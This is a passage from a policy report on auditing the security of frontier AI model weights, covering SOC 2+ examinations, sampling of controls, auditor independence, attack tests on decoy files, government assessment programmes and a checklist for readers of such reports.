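For now, the SL5 Task Force looks like the best choice to write criteria for SL3, with help from auditors and government specialists. It could use NIST's wording where that is specific enough and hold fixed public comment periods, so that auditors could assess the criteria before the AICPA took any interest. CSA could list completed examinations in its registry. If Congress or the White House then required outside audits of weight security, the AICPA would have a reason to issue the criteria itself, and the Task Force could give it a version that auditors had already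 tried.

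## Carrying out the examination and judging the report

A developer that has chosen its weight-security criteria could still be more than a year from a Type 2 report. It has to fix its failures to meet them, run the controls for several months and keep records that an auditor can test. The CPA firm needs people who understand both audit evidence and the theft of large files. Readers of the report need a way to tell whether the firm did the work properly.

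### The readiness review

In a readiness review, the developer compares its controls with the criteria before the auditor starts the tests that will appear in the report. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar first step for AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. The company chooses which agents to include, then fixes any gaps AIUC finds in the company's policies, safeguards and test procedures. Most organizations finish the assessment in about four to eight weeks. Preparing for model-weight security criteria would probably take much longer, because the developer might have to buy hardware or move a research team to another cluster.

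The developer should start by searching for copies of the weights. If it finds one on a forgotten test server, it can delete the copy before the examination period begins. An auditor who found the same copy in the fifth month would have to report a deviation.

The developer should also try to produce the evidence. For example, managers could ask in June for a list of everyone who could copy the weights on January 15. If the engineers can produce only a current list, the auditor can't test a limit that applies at all times, and the developer has to start keeping fuller logs before the examination period begins.

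The CPA firm that will perform the examination can point out gaps at this stage. But it can't take charge of designing or running the controls, because it would later be judging its own work. A developer that wants help building its defences should hire a different firm.

### Choosing between Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report is a sensible first step because it can reveal design errors that the developer could fix before spending months collecting evidence. For example, an auditor might discover that one administrator can switch off the two-person approval rule. But a Type 1 opinion can't show that no more than 20 people could copy the weights at any time last year, so readers need a Type 2 report for that.

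The first Type 2 report could cover three or six months, and later ones twelve. The periods should follow each other without a break. If one ended on June 30 and the next began on October 1, no auditor would have tested the controls for July through September, and a thief might need only an afternoon to steal the weights. Companies often cover the time since their last report with a "bridge letter", in which management states whether the controls have changed. The auditor doesn't examine this letter, so it is much weaker evidence than a report.

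### Outside specialists

A CPA who performs a SOC examination must have deep expertise in subjects such as information security, as the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Even a CPA with that expertise might not know how to check that a device limits traffic to 25 kilobits a second, or that a server's network card has no backdoor. The CPA's firm can hire an outside specialist for such checks.

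The firm remains responsible for the whole opinion, even if the specialist's mistake makes it wrong. It has to assess the specialist's competence, capabilities and objectivity, agree on the work the specialist will do, and decide whether the results are good enough to rely on. A clean opinion does not mention specialists, so readers may have to ask who inspected the hardware.

The auditor may know too little to recognize a specialist's poor work. For example, a specialist could report that a flaw in a chip is harmless, and few accountants could tell if that was wrong. The firm could ask a second specialist to check the most important judgements, but this would cost more. The UK's audit regulator consulted until July 2026 on clearer duties for auditors who evaluate outside experts (CAQ, 2026).

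Other CPA firms may also take part. NJCPA's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board Approves Revisions to Attestation Standards* (2024) explains that the standards now distinguish a "participating practitioner", who belongs to the engagement team, from a "referred-to practitioner", who doesn't. A foreign firm that inspected a data centre under the auditor's direction would be a participating practitioner. If the firm instead did its own examination and the auditor's report referred to it, readers would need to look at that work too.

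### What the independence rules ask

The AICPA's ethics code requires the CPA firm to be independent of the developer. For example, members of the engagement team generally can't own the developer's shares, and the firm can't manage parts of the developer's business.

The AICPA wrote most of these rules with financial audits in mind. Its ethics committee adopted clarifications in November 2025 for attestation engagements that start on or after June 15, 2026 (AICPA (2025)). The code now refers to the "period covered by the attest report" instead of the period covered by the financial statements (Mullins, *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements*).

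Suppose a Type 2 report covers July 2026 to June 2027. A CPA firm ran the developer's access system until the end of September, and the developer hires the firm as its auditor in January. The firm was not independent for the first three months of the period, so it probably can't sign the report. The revision makes this clearer, but Mullins notes that it doesn't change the intent of the code. According to NASBA's *Professional Standards Spotlight* (2026), the revision should not significantly affect the rules of state accountancy boards, which license CPAs.

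The ethics change due on December 15, 2026 excludes outside specialists, internal auditors and referred-to practitioners from the engagement team, as Mullins reports in *PEEC adopts revised definition of 'attest engagement team'*. The change could help CPA firms hire specialists from the small group of people who understand weight security, some of whom have probably worked for developers or own their shares. However, the firm still has to judge whether a specialist is objective, and a former engineer with most of her savings in the developer's stock would be a poor choice.

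Whoever maintains the weight criteria could set stricter rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships. It also calls for a waiting period before people move between industry and audit jobs, in either direction.

Suppliers can create conflicts too. According to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, if a vendor of audit software is a "responsible party" for something in the examination, the auditor has to be independent of both the vendor and the client. The auditor would also have to be independent of a cloud company that joined the examination and signed its own assertion about the data centres, so a large accounting firm that has a joint business with that company might have to turn down the work.

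### Testing the controls

Auditors can ask staff how a control works, watch it operate, inspect its records or repeat it themselves. They judge the evidence by its relevance and reliability (O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms*). Asking staff is usually the least reliable method, because an engineer may believe that a rule applies everywhere when one old server doesn't enforce it.

If the developer prepares a list of the year's approvals and the auditor tests some of them, the tests can't reveal an access change that isn't on the list. The auditor should take the changes directly from the storage system's log, or watch someone extract them, and then look for the matching approvals.

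Auditors often test only a sample of the times a frequently performed control was carried out, and 25 items is a common sample size. Suppose 5% of the changes to permissions lacked the required second approval. An auditor who picked 25 changes at random would have about a 28% chance (0.95 to the power 25) of finding no deviations.

| Items tested, with no deviation found | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate |
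|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 5% |

These figures assume that the year's changes far outnumber the sample. One deviation in a small sample matters because the true failure rate could be much higher than the sample rate. If the auditor finds one deviation in 25 sampled changes, the best estimate of the failure rate is 4%, but the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 18%.

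Samples of this size can be adequate for ordinary controls, where a few missed approvals rarely cause serious harm, but they are a poor way to look for a single unauthorized copy of the weights. If one of 140 approvals in a year was improper, a sample of 25 would miss it 82% of the time. The auditor should therefore check every change with a simple program, which takes little effort when the log is complete. Sampling still makes sense for slower work, such as reading the interviews in staff screening files.

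If an automated control limits access to 20 people, one attempt to add a 21st may be enough to show that the limit works that day. The auditor then has to examine every change to the software that enforces the limit, to check that nobody changed or disabled the limit during the rest of the period.

### Using attack tests as evidence

An outside team that tries to steal a decoy weight file can give the auditor evidence not found in any access list. How much the auditor can rely on the results depends partly on who hired the team.

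If the developer hired the testers, it may have steered them away from its weakest systems. The auditor should read the contract, check the testers' experience and find out which attacks the developer forbade. The proposed attestation standards include requirements on specialists and other people's reports that could apply to the testers. According to the Journal of Accountancy, these requirements exist because the standards cover such a wide range of subjects that management may sometimes use a specialist to measure or evaluate one, and the auditor may need another person's report as evidence.

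The auditor could instead hire the testers as its own specialists and choose their targets. This would make the results more credible, but the developer would have to let the CPA firm organize an attack on its most valuable systems. Many developers would probably prefer to hire a team they already trust and let the auditor watch.

The results can affect several criteria. Suppose the testers take over an automated account and use it to copy the decoy. If the developer left that account out when it counted who can copy the weights, the count was wrong and the auditor has to recheck the access criterion. If the copying should have triggered an alert but nobody responded, the auditor also has evidence against the criterion on investigating alerts. Even if the developer repairs both faults within a week, they still belong in a report on the period in which they existed.

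If the testers fail to reach the decoy, the auditor still gives an opinion only on the criteria. The entry in the table of tests might read: "Inspected the contract and the testers' report; watched the team repeat two attacks after the repairs." If the team concludes that it found no route to the weights, the developer can include that conclusion in a separate part of the report that the auditor's opinion does not cover.

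### Finishing the report

Before signing, the auditor asks management to confirm in writing that it has disclosed everything relevant, including known incidents. The auditor also asks about events since the period ended. If a developer learns in February that someone copied its weights the previous November, an auditor who has not yet signed the report covering that month has to consider what the theft reveals about the controls.

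The AICPA's description criteria also require management to describe some incidents, such as those caused by controls that did not work. A theft from a research cluster outside the system boundary might not be covered. The weight criteria could cover such thefts by requiring management to disclose every known unauthorized copy of the weights, wherever it was made.

Management can respond in the report to the auditor's findings. It might say that a software fault gave 31 people access for two days and that it has since fixed the fault. Readers should treat this as the developer's account unless the auditor tested the repair.

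### The market for quick reports

Some audit software vendors promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours. In the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, warns that such speed may reduce quality and objectivity. Most of these vendors are not CPA firms, so they refer clients to networks of accounting firms, often small, that sign the reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes reports from some high-volume firms that are identical except for the client's logo.

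The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper to prepare and available to more companies. This is partly true, since software can collect records that staff would otherwise copy by hand, and Linton acknowledges the benefit. The critics also have a commercial interest, because they work for firms that compete with the sellers of cheap reports. But readers can't rely on a report that a vendor wrote and an auditor signed without doing the tests.

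Arrangements between vendors and auditors can also threaten the auditor's independence. The Journal of Accountancy gives examples of contracts in which the vendor sets the examination fee, imposes a deadline or charges the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor that depends on one vendor for most of its clients has a strong reason not to upset that vendor with a critical report.

In May 2026, the AICPA issued an alert to peer reviewers, the CPAs who check other CPA firms' work. If a firm's SOC 2 reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients, reviewers should treat the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning the firm did not follow the professional standards in all material respects. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers often can't detect this duplication from one engagement file, so when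 the risk looks high they may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. A firm that fails may have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review its completed work. The AICPA planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews starting June 1.

The AICPA relies mainly on peer review and licensing to address the quality problem. Pawlicki says most firms do the work properly. Licensed CPAs who sign reports without doing the work should expect peer reviewers to find deficiencies, and signatories who lack a licence or have not enrolled in peer review are breaking state law. The AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about one vendor and has promised to act against members who broke the rules and to help state regulators pursue unlicensed firms (AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*).

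These remedies are useful but slow. Peer reviews usually happen every three years, so a bad report could circulate for a long time before anyone checks the work behind it. A customer can then demand a new examination, but neither the customer nor the developer can recover stolen weights. Peer reviewers would also need to know something about weight security to notice that an auditor had tested the wrong network connection.

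Examinations against model-weight criteria are harder to mass-produce at first, because only about a dozen developers are likely buyers and their systems differ greatly. A government deadline could change this, since developers who need reports by the same date may choose whichever firm promises the fastest work. Standard software would also miss much of what matters. For example, a tool connected to a developer's cloud accounts can list the users of those accounts, but it can't find a copy of the weights on a server it isn't connected to.

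The owner of the criteria could set minimum tests as well as minimum security requirements. It could require auditors to check every permission change, inspect each hardware limiter and describe their specialists' qualifications in the report. The AICPA is exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating firms a badge of quality (Journal of Accountancy). A general badge would help readers avoid the worst firms, but it would not show that a firm can examine a training cluster.

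### Government assessments

US government programmes already check whether companies protect sensitive information, and their assessors could test many of the same controls as a SOC 2+ examination. FedRAMP, for example, authorizes cloud services for federal agencies. In its traditional process, an accredited assessment company tests the service against a baseline from NIST SP 800-53 and tries to break into it. A federal official then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. The provider must keep reporting on its security afterwards. Since 2025, FedRAMP has been developing a faster process with more automated checks.

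The Defense Department adds its own requirements for cloud services that hold its data, up to Impact Level 6 for secret information. Its officials make the final decision on whether to authorize a service and can withdraw the authorization. They can also use classified intelligence about attackers, which an ordinary CPA firm can't see. For the higher RAND levels, this access is a major advantage over a SOC 2+ examination.

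The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defence contractors. Level 2 requires a contractor to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which RAND includes in its SL3 benchmark. Some contractors can assess themselves, while others need an accredited assessor to assess them every three years. At Level 3, government staff assess additional requirements. A contractor can pass conditionally with a limited set of gaps, but has to close them within 180 days.

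A CMMC certificate could support one part of an SL3 examination if the assessor covered the systems that hold the weights. Assessors are unlikely to cover those systems by default, because CMMC concerns government information on contractors' systems and FedRAMP concerns services that agencies use. A developer could get both a CMMC certificate and FedRAMP authorization for a government chatbot while storing the weights of its newest model on a research cluster that no assessor had examined. The government could ask for wider coverage in a contract, but that would be a new requirement for weights.

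### The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Information security, including model theft, is one of four types of risk they want auditors to examine. They also want auditors to be able to define criteria themselves, but in a SOC 2+ examination the developer agrees to the criteria beforehand and can decline strict ones.

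Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit provides. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mostly about particular systems. AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

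These levels measure something different from "reasonable assurance" in a SOC 2 opinion. An auditor could have excellent evidence that the controls on three clusters met the criteria and know nothing about a fourth cluster that the developer had hidden. More samples from the first three would not reveal it, so the auditor would have to check the developer's chip purchases, electricity use or payments to cloud companies for signs of another site. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see information about how a developer allocates its computing power.

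They also object to reports that stay in use after the facts have changed. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For model weights, a finding about outbound data could expire when the developer adds a network connection. This would be a considerable improvement on an annual SOC 2 report, but somebody would have to monitor the connections and tell readers about the change.

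The table compares these routes for an examination of weight security. The SOC 2+ row describes a possible examination, and the last row describes a proposal.

| Route | Assessor | Access | Depth | What outsiders see | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2+ with weight criteria | A CPA firm, with specialists | Systems and records within the agreed boundary | Tests of controls over several months | Usually little, unless a registry lists the examination | The opinion records the failure; customers decide what to do |
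| FedRAMP, traditional process | An accredited assessment company; a federal official decides | The cloud service that agencies use | A full set of controls and an attack test, with continuing checks | A public list of authorized services | Agencies may refuse or stop using the service |
| Defense Department authorization | Outside or government assessors; a department official decides | The service that holds the department's data | FedRAMP's controls and stricter additions | Little, especially for secret systems | The department may refuse or withdraw authorization |
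| CMMC, second level | The contractor or an accredited assessor | Systems that handle sensitive government information | 110 requirements, with a full assessment every three years | Little, because results go to a government database | The contractor can't win contracts that require the level |
| AAL-2 | Independent experts in AI and security | Private information from across the company | Company-wide risks, with less reliance on the company's statements | A summary or redacted report | Depends on buyers, insurers and future laws |

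The government programmes have the clearest consequences because an official can refuse to buy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to use this power to require frontier AI audits in procurement. They also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. A SOC 2+ examination could start sooner than these audits because it already has licensed auditors and established rules. Its tests could also save time in a wider audit, which would still have to look for systems and copies that the developer left out.

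### A reader's checklist

A reader with access to a SOC 2+ report on weight security can check these points before relying on it:

- **Criteria and version.** Find the weight criteria and read their limits, because a limit of 500 people can produce the same clean opinion as a limit of 20. Check the version of the trust services criteria too. Reports for the same months could use different ones, since the AICPA plans to allow early adoption of its 2027 draft (Umesh).
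- **Opinion.** Look for the weight criteria by name in the auditor's opinion, and for words such as "except for".
- **Systems.** Check that the boundary includes every system that holds a full copy of the weights.
- **Outsourced hosting.** Get the cloud company's report and see whether it covers the controls the developer expects of its supplier, which Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting* calls complementary subservice organization controls.
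- **Period.** Confirm that the report is Type 2, and look for untested months since the previous report and since the end of this one.
- **Exceptions.** Read the table of tests even if the opinion is clean. Note how many items the auditor checked, how long each failure lasted and whether anyone tested the repair.
- **Testers.** Check that the signatory is a licensed CPA firm and ask for its latest peer review. Then ask who inspected the hardware, who carried out the attack tests and who hired them.
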